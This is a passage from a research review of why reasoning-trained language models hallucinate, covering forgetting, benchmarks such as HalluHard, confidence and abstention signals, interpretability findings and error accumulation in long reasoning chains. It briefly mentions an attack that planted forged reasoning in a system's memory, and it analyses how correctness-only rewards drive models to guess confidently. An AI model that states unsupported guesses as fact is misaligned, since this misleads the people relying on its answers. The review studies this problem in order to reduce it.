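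The results support the predicted direction, but the models were far smaller than current ones and had no training beyond supervised fine-tuning. The journal identifies the paper's reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech. These initials and affiliations match two of the theory's authors, so a more independent test would be useful.

### Could reasoning training remove facts?

Missing knowledge could explain a rise in hallucination, and not just its level, only if reasoning training made facts unavailable. The training could erase a fact from the weights (forgetting), or leave it there but make the model fail to produce it (blocked recall).

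The model would have to lose a lot of knowledge for that alone to cause a large rise in errors. In the invented example from earlier, the error share rose from 0.305 to 0.471 because the model went from attempting 60% of unknown questions to attempting 95%. For lost knowledge alone to cause the same rise, the share of questions the model can answer would have to fall from 50% to about 19%. Correct answers would drop from 50% of all questions to 20%, and abstentions would rise from 20% to 33%. In the *KARL* and *TruthRL* experiments, abstention fell, which lost knowledge alone cannot explain.

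Smaller losses do occur. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) used 12 public benchmarks to compare nearly 30 models before and after various kinds of later training. It counted a question as forgotten if a model answered it correctly before and incorrectly after. An average score can hide these losses because newly correct answers offset forgotten ones.

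Most of the knowledge benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the researchers also subtracted the changes expected from lucky guesses. For a model that scores 60% both before and after on four-option questions, luck alone would turn about 5% of the answers from right to wrong.

Reasoning training that started from a base model (one fresh from pretraining) produced large gains in mathematics and logic and little forgetting overall, though forgetting was moderate for general knowledge and large for questions about culture. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an ordinary chat model, caused a similar amount of forgetting. So a reasoning model may well recall fewer facts than its base model, but these results give little reason to think it recalls fewer than a chat model made from the same base. When reasoning training started from a chat model instead, small training sets caused little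 forgetting and large ones had mixed effects.

The study is limited as evidence about hallucination. The models had to pick an option, so the study cannot show whether they would have abstained, and picking an answer from a list is easier than producing one. Harmon and colleagues also note that what they count as forgetting may be a failure to draw out knowledge the model still has.

Some evidence supports that reading. According to *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), abilities that seem lost after fine-tuning are often still present, and brief further training can bring them back. Even knowledge that developers have tried to remove can return after a little training on loosely related data. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that leading models hold nearly all of the tested facts but often fail to recall them. Letting the models think before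 answering recovered a substantial fraction of the facts they had failed to recall. If that holds generally, reasoning before answering should increase the number of facts a model can produce, so blocked recall is a poor explanation for a rise in errors.

Reinforcement learning might still do some damage. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) reports that models can lose the ability to solve problems on which every sampled answer had been correct. The reason may be that group normalisation sets all the advantages to zero when every answer in a group is right, so that group's update does nothing to protect the skill while updates from other problems change the same weights. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) also warns that models can lose skills after prolonged reinforcement learning without safeguards.

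However, in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), training on reasoning generated by a model trained with reinforcement learning barely changed scores on older mathematics tests. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on answers without reasoning lowered them most. All of this evidence concerns skills and problem-solving more than facts about people and dates, so forgetting could still cause a modest amount of hallucination.

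### What happens when a model can look things up

If missing facts cause errors, supplying the facts should remove them, and on short questions it nearly does. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 with thinking and web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, so wrong answers and abstentions together make up less than 5%. They built a harder benchmark because tests like SimpleQA no longer distinguish among good models.

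HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model being tested has to cite sources for its factual claims. An automated judge searches for each source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For programming, the judge marks a whole response as hallucinated if it contains an invented package, import or function call.

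The table gives the rates for two of the strongest models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with thinking switched on.

| Domain | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
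| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. Nearly all the drop for Opus came from research and medicine, where the answers depend on details in particular documents. Search did not help GPT-5.2 on legal cases or Opus on programming.

Search worked best against invented references. On the research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus and only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

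Some of the remaining 30% may still come from missing knowledge, because search does not supply all of it. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so a model might find the right paper and still have to guess at its contents. Missing knowledge also does not fully explain the half that search removed, because those errors depended on the model's willingness to guess as well.

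HalluHard counts unsupported claims, and a claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it, so 60% is not the share of Opus 4.5's statements that were false. The rate covers only claims a model makes, so it doesn't measure how often the model abstained. To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 questions in each domain other than programming and checked up to five claims per response. On about 120 claims from research questions, the judge agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

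Other results from the benchmark fit the knowledge-gap explanation. Within the GPT-5 family, the average hallucination rate falls from 85.1% for the smallest model to 75.9% for the middle one and 71.8% for the largest. Turning thinking on lowered GPT-5.2's average from 58.8% to 53.8%, while DeepSeek's thinking and non-thinking models differed by only one point, so thinking did not noticeably increase hallucination in either case. More thinking did not always help, since GPT-5.2 did better on legal cases at low effort than at medium effort, though it did best at high effort.

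A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that missing knowledge is not enough on its own to cause hallucination. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and research papers and others about works they had made up. The models abstained more often on the invented works and hallucinated more on the obscure real ones. If ignorance alone produced false answers, the models should have hallucinated most on the invented works, since they can't know anything about them.

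Fan and colleagues suggest that guessing is worthwhile for real but obscure works because traces of them in the training data give a guess some chance of being right. This fits a binary correctness reward, which discourages abstention only on questions where some attempts succeed. But models may also detect a wholly unfamiliar name more easily than a gap in their knowledge of a familiar one. Thinking made GPT-5.2 abstain more, especially on the obscure works, whereas the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less with thinking.

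## Can models tell what they do not know?

If a model cannot tell what it knows, abstaining more often means giving up right answers as readily as wrong ones, however the model is rewarded. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM*, call models' lack of awareness of their own stored knowledge the core cause of hallucination. If they are right, better scoring rules would change how often models guess but not how well they choose when to guess.

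### The error-against-coverage curve

Suppose a model gives each of its answers a confidence score, and we keep only the answers with the highest scores. Coverage is the share of questions that still get an answer. We can plot the percentage of remaining answers that are wrong at each level of coverage. At full coverage, this is the model's overall error rate. As coverage shrinks, the error rate falls if the scores are informative, because wrong answers tend to be dropped first, and stays flat if they are not.

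Changing the incentive moves a model along its curve of error rate against coverage. A penalty for errors makes the model answer fewer questions but doesn't make its confidence more informative. Better self-knowledge lowers the curve everywhere except at full coverage, where the model answers every question regardless of its confidence. More knowledge lowers the curve at full coverage too.

Imagine two models that would each get 50 out of 100 questions right if they answered them all. Each model divides the questions into two groups of 50 by confidence. Model A is right on 90% of its more confident group and 10% of the other. Model B is right on 60% of its more confident group and 40% of the other. Both models estimate these percentages correctly and answer whenever doing so raises their expected score. The scoring is the same as before, with a penalty of L points for a wrong answer.

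| Penalty L | Model A: right, wrong, abstained | A's score | Model B: right, wrong, abstained | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 50, 0 | 50 | 50, 50, 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 45, 5, 50 | 40 | 30, 20, 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 45, 5, 50 | 30 | 0, 0, 100 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1 point, both models answer half of the questions. Model A avoids 90% of its errors and loses 10% of its right answers, while Model B avoids 60% and loses 40%. The share of answers that are wrong falls from 50% to 10% for A but only to 40% for B. With a penalty of 3 points, B scores highest by never answering. It then makes no errors, so anyone who counted only errors would conclude that the penalty worked better on the model with worse self-knowledge.

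Researchers often reduce the curve to a single number. *RL-ARC* (2026), a method for training better-calibrated reasoning models, uses the area under the curve, where lower is better. Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Random confidence scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5. Model A has an AUROC of 0.90 and Model B has 0.60.

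Both models are perfectly calibrated, since their confidence in each group matches how often they are right. Calibration alone is therefore not enough for good abstention. *CALIBER* (2026) uses AUROC alongside calibration measures because a model can be well calibrated on average and still fail to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

The curve also depends on where the confidence scores come from. We can ask the model how sure it is, use the probability it assigns to its words, or calculate a score from its internal activity. If the internal score gives a much lower curve than the model's decisions about when to answer, the model has information that those decisions don't use. A better reward could then train it to use that information.

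### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Kadavath and colleagues trained a model in 2022 to predict whether a model "knows" a given fact, according to *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025). In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) broke models' internal activity down into simpler components and found some that detect whether the model recognises the person or thing in a question.

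Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how this kind of recognition affects abstention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They replaced part of the network with 30 million "features", components that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and worked out which features switched others on or off. They tested their explanation by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

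When Anthropic's researchers gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball, although it had no information about anyone by that name. When they asked about him as a user would, its response was an apology that it could not find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant switch this group on, so the model declines by default, which Anthropic described as counter-intuitive. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group more strongly.

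When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". The researchers could make the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess, by strengthening the known-answer features. When they weakened those features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical".

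The mechanism can also fail. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Several of the known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline that question too. The model seems to have recognised his name and responded as if it could also recall a paper. This could also explain why the models in Fan and colleagues' experiment abstained more on invented works than on obscure real ones.

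Lindsey and colleagues attribute the apology in the Batkin example to fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to avoid such guesses when it acts as an assistant. So later training can connect abstention to a sense of unfamiliarity, even though pretraining favours a plausible guess.

However, the account of the circuit is incomplete. The researchers had to change features by large amounts to get interesting effects, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from the successes. They studied only one model, which does not write a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

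### Known and unknown questions

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar signal across whole sets of factual questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and labelled it known if at least seven were right and unknown if at least seven were wrong. They dropped the remaining questions. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, at the end of each question and before any answer. The average activations differed between known and unknown questions, and adding a multiple of that difference pushed the model towards answering or abstaining. Their method, CASAL, trains part of a single layer to make this change permanent.

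On the PopQA question set, the original model gave wrong answers to 74.4% of the unknown questions. After training on a separate group of questions from the same set, it gave wrong answers to 23.4%, while its refusals on known questions rose only from 18.2% to 19.1%. A model without self-knowledge could not have reduced its wrong answers this much with so few extra refusals on known questions. However, its accuracy on the known questions fell from 91.1% to 84.3%.

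The signal carried over to questions outside the training set. After training on the TriviaQA question set, the model gave wrong answers to 11.7% of the unknown questions in a different set, EntityQA. The paper reports a rate of 50.7% before training, but this figure and the accuracy beside it exactly match those for TriviaQA, and another table gives a different accuracy for EntityQA. The figures for the two sets may have been mixed up, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

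Ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO on the same training questions reached a similar 12.8% on EntityQA, though it made the model refuse slightly more of the known questions. A reward can apparently use the signal too. Yang and colleagues favour the incentive explanation because they think models already represent what they know. Their results fit this explanation, but the experiments tested a remedy and did not establish why the models guessed.

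Yang and colleagues did not systematically test CASAL on reasoning models. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) reports experiments on reasoning models in which simple classifiers could separate questions the model would solve from those it would not, using only the model's internal state at the end of the question, before any reasoning. The same signals tracked how much reasoning a question would need. But this work focused on mathematics, where a model can fail because of a calculation error rather than a missing fact.

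### Confident errors

A model can also be confidently wrong on a question it can answer correctly. Simhi and colleagues separated errors made without the relevant knowledge from errors made despite it. They asked three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each question six times. They counted a question as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if all six were wrong. They then asked the known questions again with different instructions.

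The models got about 4–6% of the known questions wrong on TriviaQA and 7–14% on another set, Natural Questions. Even harmless instructions could cause an error. Llama 3.1 correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the original prompt, but answered Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

To check their classification, the researchers adjusted the models' activations in a direction associated with correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13–21% of the errors the models made despite knowing the answer, but only 5–7% of those they made without knowing it. The adjustment supplies no new facts, so the difference suggests that the two groups differ in what the model has stored. But most errors in both groups remained, so the check is far from conclusive for any one question.

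Of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, between 9% and 43% came with high certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. A penalty for wrong answers would do little to prevent these high-certainty errors. They were more likely than other errors to recur when the wording of the instructions changed, which suggests that they are not just noise.

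Errors made despite knowledge are still a small part of the total. With realistic prompts, Llama got 5.2% of its known TriviaQA questions wrong. Since it knew 66% of the questions, that is about 3.4% of the whole set, while it got 30.6% wrong in all six attempts. Errors made despite knowledge would therefore be about a tenth of all errors on TriviaQA, and a similar calculation gives about a twentieth on Natural Questions. Only a fraction of these errors are confident. The range of 9–43% does not cover errors made without knowledge, which are far more common and could be more or less confident.

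Simhi and colleagues also counted any answer that did not match the expected one as a hallucination, so their study can't show whether the models would have abstained if given the chance.

Repeated sampling is also an imperfect way to find out what a model knows. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) examined questions that three models had failed in all 128 attempts. The models gradually began to answer some of them correctly during reinforcement learning, which the paper interprets as the recovery of suppressed knowledge. Some of the improvement on the training questions could also come from lucky guesses that the reward reinforced. Either way, six or ten wrong answers do not prove that a fact is missing, and some of the "unknown" questions in both HACK and CASAL may reflect blocked recall.

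A model's internal signals can reveal some errors that its apparent confidence does not. Simhi and colleagues compared several methods for deciding when a model should abstain. Those based on the model's certainty did well overall but poorly on confident errors. Probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations, did almost as well on confident errors as on the rest. The activations therefore contain information that the model's output probabilities do not fully reflect.

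Probes trained with one type of prompt worked nearly as well with the others, with a difference of less than 5%. But a probe trained on data that had not been tailored to a particular model was worse at detecting that model's errors. Models also fail on different questions. Two models' errors overlapped by only 9–16%, even among questions that both knew. A developer would probably need to train a new probe for each model, and could not assume that two models have the same weak points.

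### "Incentives or Ontology?"

In a stronger version of the self-knowledge argument, a reward has no signal to use. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that hallucination is an unavoidable result of the transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. A transformer learns which words tend to go together and, in their view, has no separate access to what is true. On subjects that its training text barely covers, it has learned only weak patterns, so it fills the gap with something plausible.

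They also argue that a transformer must always produce a next word. In their view, a low probability shows only that a pattern is rare, so the model cannot distinguish a rare fact from a missing one. No internal state would then correspond to "I do not know." The model could learn to write the phrase, but only in contexts similar to those where it had seen it. Rewards could change how often the phrase appeared without helping the model use it in the right places.

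Their evidence comes from their earlier paper, *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025). They generated 17,726 questions and answers about American rivers from a structured database, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, on data in which "I don't know" replaced incorrect answers. By their measure, only 56.7% of the model's abstentions were appropriate, which they describe as barely better than chance. They then built a system that checks each claim against the database and abstains if the database does not support it. All of its abstentions were appropriate, and it gave no false answers to questions where it should have abstained.

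The first result is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because the study counted an abstention as appropriate if the database did not support the claim, whether or not the model knew the answer. A model that admitted ignorance about an obscure river would be marked wrong if the river was in the database. Before fine-tuning, the model answered only 16.7% of the questions correctly, so even random abstentions would mostly have fallen on questions it could not answer. The study also ran each experiment only once and never varied a reward, so the results cannot show that rewards fail.

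The checking system was almost guaranteed to succeed because it abstains when the database does not support a claim, and the evaluation uses the same criterion to define an appropriate abstention. The evaluation also assumed that the system would extract every claim correctly from the model's text, and a language model had filled in about 15% of the database's attributes. The experiment shows that an outside check can block unsupported statements about subjects the database covers, but not whether the model has any internal sign that it does not know something.

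The circuit and activation studies suggest that models can tell what they do not know. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some features respond to unfamiliar names, others make the model more likely to decline to answer, and changing the known-answer features can turn a refusal into a guess. Yang and colleagues found a difference between known and unknown questions before the model began its answer, and used it to reduce wrong answers without changing the architecture. A model that must always produce a next word can still decline, because it can produce the words "I don't know."

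Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that these signals measure familiarity, which is still a statistical pattern and not an awareness of ignorance. That may be true, but a model can abstain usefully without such awareness, as long as it has a signal that is higher, on average, for questions it would get right. Model A in the earlier example could get its confidence entirely from familiarity and still avoid 90% of its errors.

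A weaker version of their argument is more convincing. The Karpathy error shows that a claim can be familiar to a model and still be false, and a model that has often read the same falsehood may have no internal sign that it is false. An outside check can catch errors like these when a reward for abstaining cannot. This limits how far better incentives could reduce hallucination, but it does not show that incentives have no effect.

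### Does reasoning training damage the signal?

Reasoning training could harm abstention in two ways. It could make a model's confidence less informative about which answers are right, which would raise its curve. Or it could leave that information intact but make the model more willing to answer, which would move it along the same curve. The grading-incentive account mainly predicts the second.

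*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured the confidence of Qwen3-8B, an open model, during correctness-only training with GRPO, with thinking mode switched off. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy improved, but a measure of overconfidence also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362. Because this training rewards only correct answers, it does not reward lower confidence in wrong ones.

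This is clear damage to calibration, but the curve may not have changed. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.80 in one answer and 0.95 in another before training, and training raises these to 0.97 and 0.99. The order of the scores is the same, so a curve based on them is the same too. But if the model abstains below 0.90, it would decline the first question before training and answer both afterwards. Raising the cut-off to 0.98 would restore the original behaviour.

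To find out whether training harms the signal, we need to know whether it changes how answers rank by confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports both calibration and AUROC for models trained only on correctness. In one set of results, accuracy was 64.2%, AUROC was 0.73, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 31.5 percentage points. In another, accuracy was 43.9%, AUROC was 0.64, and the gap was 51.5 points. If the gap came entirely from overconfidence, average confidence was about 95% in both sets, despite the 20-point difference in accuracy.

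The confidence scores were therefore far too high but still somewhat informative. Their AUROC values lie between those of Model A and Model B, so a suitable cut-off would remove more wrong answers than right ones. These figures alone do not show whether the scores were more informative before training.

Overconfidence can also increase before reasoning training begins. Simhi and colleagues compared Mistral before and after instruction tuning, looking at errors the model made despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. About 20% of these errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base model, and about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9 after instruction tuning. A reasoning model built from an instruction-tuned one could inherit some of this overconfidence, so we can't attribute all of its overconfidence to the reward used in reasoning training.

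These studies give stronger evidence that training inflates confidence than that it destroys the underlying signal. The classifiers in *Stop Before You Fail* worked on models that had already been trained to reason, so some of the signal survives that training, at least in mathematics. The evidence is weaker for factual questions, where the difference matters most for hallucination. If training has only inflated the model's confidence, a higher cut-off could restore abstention while losing few right answers. If it has also made confidence less informative, the same reduction in errors would mean losing more right answers, as it does for Model B.

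## Do errors build up over long chains of reasoning?

A model that knows a fact can still answer wrongly if it slips while reasoning. If errors accumulate, the rate of such slips (s in the earlier formula) should grow with the length of the chain.

### The step-error model

Suppose each step has the same chance e of being wrong, whatever happened in the steps before it. A chain of n steps then contains at least one error with probability

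1 − (1 − e)^n

If the error rate per step, e, is 1%, a chain of 50 steps has a 39% chance of containing an error. If the model corrects 80% of its errors before using them, the rate of uncorrected errors is 0.2% per step, and the chance that the chain contains one falls to about 10%.

| Steps | No repair | 80% of slips repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 50 | 39% | 10% |
| 200 | 87% | 33% |
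| 500 | 99% | 63% |

The formula also fits a long answer with many claims, like those in HalluHard, where every added claim could be false.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same model to calculate how many steps a task can have before the chance of finishing it without a mistake drops to 50%. The limit is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and about 690 at 99.9%. The paper offers this only as an illustration, because it assumes that steps are independent and that the language model never corrects itself, and neither assumption holds for real chains of reasoning.

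### Reuse and repair

Yu and colleagues examine a chain of reasoning in which a model was asked for the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. The model gave the remainder of 1024 as 29 instead of 1, got three more remainders wrong, and used them in later multiplications. Its final answer was 27 instead of 3. Correcting only the last line would have left the earlier errors in place.

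Reusing earlier results makes it harder for a model to recover from a mistake. A model that would otherwise have a good chance of noticing a slip may instead treat it as established and build on it. Reuse doesn't change the chance that a chain contains at least one error, since that depends only on the steps up to the first mistake.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier mistakes lead to later ones. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Even so, when the models had to answer without thinking first, the best of them (Qwen3-32B) had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, but the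 model was almost always right on the first turn.

The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when the earlier answers were all correct, and it fell further as the proportion of errors rose. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, this further drop is good evidence that past mistakes cause new ones. Larger models were no less prone to this effect.

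However, the effect disappeared when models thought before each answer, and thinking models could also complete far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a written chain of reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. So the clearest demonstration of error reuse comes from models that were not reasoning. The errors were also inserted into answers to earlier turns, so the results don't show how a reasoning model treats a false step in its current chain.

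Reliability also depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a simple counter, which the model writes out and increases by one at each step, stays accurate where the running total fails. The total requires a lookup and a two-digit addition each time. A single value of e for "reasoning" would therefore mean very little.

Models seem to repair errors less often than their visible self-checking suggests. Hu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that reflection mostly confirms the model's existing answer and rarely changes it, so an 80% repair rate may be optimistic. Yu and colleagues rate the evidence that unchecked claims accumulate as limited or mixed, since a longer chain gives a model more chances to correct errors as well as to make them. The direct evidence they cite that errors are reused comes from an attack that planted forged reasoning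 in a system's memory, and it doesn't show how often ordinary errors spread.

### Li and Ng's comparison

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) makes the best-known case that errors build up in reasoning models. It compares six ordinary chat models with six reasoning models, in pairs. Two of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four were smaller models trained by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by R1.

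The reasoning models did worse on all three tests. In two of these, TruthfulQA and the Chinese-language HalluQA, the model writes an answer and another language model judges whether it is truthful. In the third, HaluEval-QA, the model picks the correct answer to a question from two candidates. DeepSeek-V3 got 70.6% right on HaluEval-QA and R1 got 51.8%. The gap was smaller on TruthfulQA, where V3 was truthful on 53.0% of the questions and R1 on 45.2%.

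Li and Ng then took 200 random HaluEval-QA questions that V3 had got right and R1 had got wrong, and read R1's reasoning to find out why. The most common cause was a false step in the reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The second most common was a final answer that contradicted correct reasoning. In a third group, R1 had worked out enough to answer correctly but kept going and ended up wrong. The rest included unfinished outputs and answers that did not match the reference for other reasons.

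HaluEval-QA makes both models choose one of two answers, so a greater willingness to answer cannot easily explain why R1 made more errors. But R1 barely beat the 50% expected from random choice. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen that learned from R1 got only 11.6%, and even the ordinary chat model it was paired with got 38.4%. A lack of knowledge alone would not push a model that far below chance. Some of the errors may come from the test's format, or from a systematic preference for the more elaborate answer.

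The classification also doesn't show that errors accumulate. A chain that ends in a wrong answer will usually contain a false statement, even if that statement is only the answer itself. To show accumulation, the researchers would need evidence that later steps depended on an earlier false one. They also chose only questions where R1 did worse, so the sample can't be used to measure how often reasoning corrected V3's mistakes.

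The models in each pair differ in more than their reward, as in other comparisons of whole training recipes. And in Li and Ng's own results, OpenAI's o1 was more truthful on all three tests than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

### How the reward could produce false steps

Li and Ng blame rewards that depend only on the final answer, and support this with three mathematical arguments.

One explanation is unstable training. If a model's chance p of answering correctly is small, a binary reward gives it no signal on most attempts and a large one on a rare success. The variance of the update is proportional to p(1 − p), which is small when p is small, but the updates still vary widely relative to their average. At p = 1% the standard deviation is about ten times the mean, while at p = 50% the two are equal. This explains why learning on hard questions is erratic, but not why the errors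 should favour hallucination.

Another argument is that a model has to keep trying varied answers to find the ones that earn a reward, and that this randomness produces falsehoods. Li and Ng assume the need for variety and do not derive it from the reward. Hu and colleagues review several studies in which reinforcement learning made a model's outputs less varied, so this is probably the weakest of the three arguments.

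The last argument is about confident errors. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, no sample in the group is right, so training doesn't change the answer. This shows that a binary reward can fail to remove a confident falsehood, but not that it creates one. Training would also fail to change a model that always abstained on the question.

The reward can also reinforce false steps in a simpler way, through how training assigns credit. In the usual form of GRPO, every word of a response gets the same advantage. If a chain has ten steps, two of them false, and still reaches the right answer, training makes all ten steps more likely. The false steps may then lead to wrong answers on later questions.

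To address this, Li and Ng designed a training method called FSPO. It splits the reasoning into sentences, and an automatic checker compares each with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the usual reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer. It also reverses the direction of the update for false sentences in successful responses and true sentences in unsuccessful ones.

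Training Qwen2.5-7B with FSPO on 2,000 multi-step factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems raised its score on HaluEval-QA from 48.0% to 83.0%, and on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K from 65.2% to 89.5%. The more useful comparison is with plain GRPO on the same data, which FSPO outperformed on both HaluEval-QA and a mathematics test. The two methods produced responses of about the same length, so shorter chains cannot explain FSPO's advantage.

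This is reasonable evidence that false steps depend partly on the reward. If so, error accumulation and incentives are not fully separate causes, since a reward that ignores the reasoning can raise both s and the model's willingness to answer. FSPO may change both at once, because its reward is 0 for a response that abstains and makes no checkable claims, but below 0 for a wrong answer that rests on contradicted claims.

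### Thinking switched on or off

Keeping a model's weights fixed and changing only how much it reasons gives a cleaner test of the effect of reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) does this with six models that can answer with or without a reasoning chain. The table gives the paper's SimpleQA results, with the abstentions and the last column calculated from the other figures.

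| Model | Correct, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Abstained, off → on | Attempts that were right, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% | 38% → 36% |
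| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% | 8% → 9% |

Thinking reduced wrong answers in four of the six models. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, gave more wrong answers but also more correct ones, because they attempted many more questions. If false reasoning steps had spoiled many answers, a smaller share of attempts should have been correct. That share rose slightly for Gemini and fell by two percentage points for Claude, a drop that a few harder questions among the new attempts could explain.

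The conditions were not perfectly matched. Reasoning can't be turned off completely in GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, so the researchers used the lowest setting, which produces few or no reasoning steps. When thinking was on, the researchers also told Claude to use its whole thinking budget.

If errors build up during reasoning, the problem should be worse on questions with several steps. FRAMES has questions such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died, where a wrong year leads to a wrong album. Yet thinking raised accuracy on FRAMES for all six models, by between 2.4 and 50.3 points. Wrong answers rose for only two of them. One was GPT-5, which, without thinking, had declined to answer 75% of the questions.

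### Larger reasoning budgets

Zhao and colleagues' main experiment tested the effect of longer thinking, which is a different change from switching thinking on. They ran 14 reasoning models at several thinking lengths, on samples of 600 to 824 questions from three factual tests. To vary the length, they changed an effort setting or a thinking limit for some models, and for others they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop.

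Longer reasoning rarely improved accuracy by much, and it often increased errors. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's error share rose by more than 15 percentage points as its average chain grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens (words or pieces of words). The error share rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It fell for two models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning.

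The researchers then checked how the model had previously responded to each question it newly got wrong. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort, and the other 5% were on questions it had got right. On the other two tests, more than 85% of its new errors were on questions it had declined. Willingness to answer also explains the improvements. In 93.1% of the cases where Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer on SimpleQA, it abstained instead.

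Most of the change is therefore in the answering rates and very little in slips. But false steps can affect the answering rates too. In one example, gpt-oss-20b abstained at low effort when asked about an award. With more effort, it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong, and invented supporting details along the way. The chain built up unjustified confidence in a guess rather than spoiling an answer the model knew. This raises A_u, the share of unknown questions that the model attempts.

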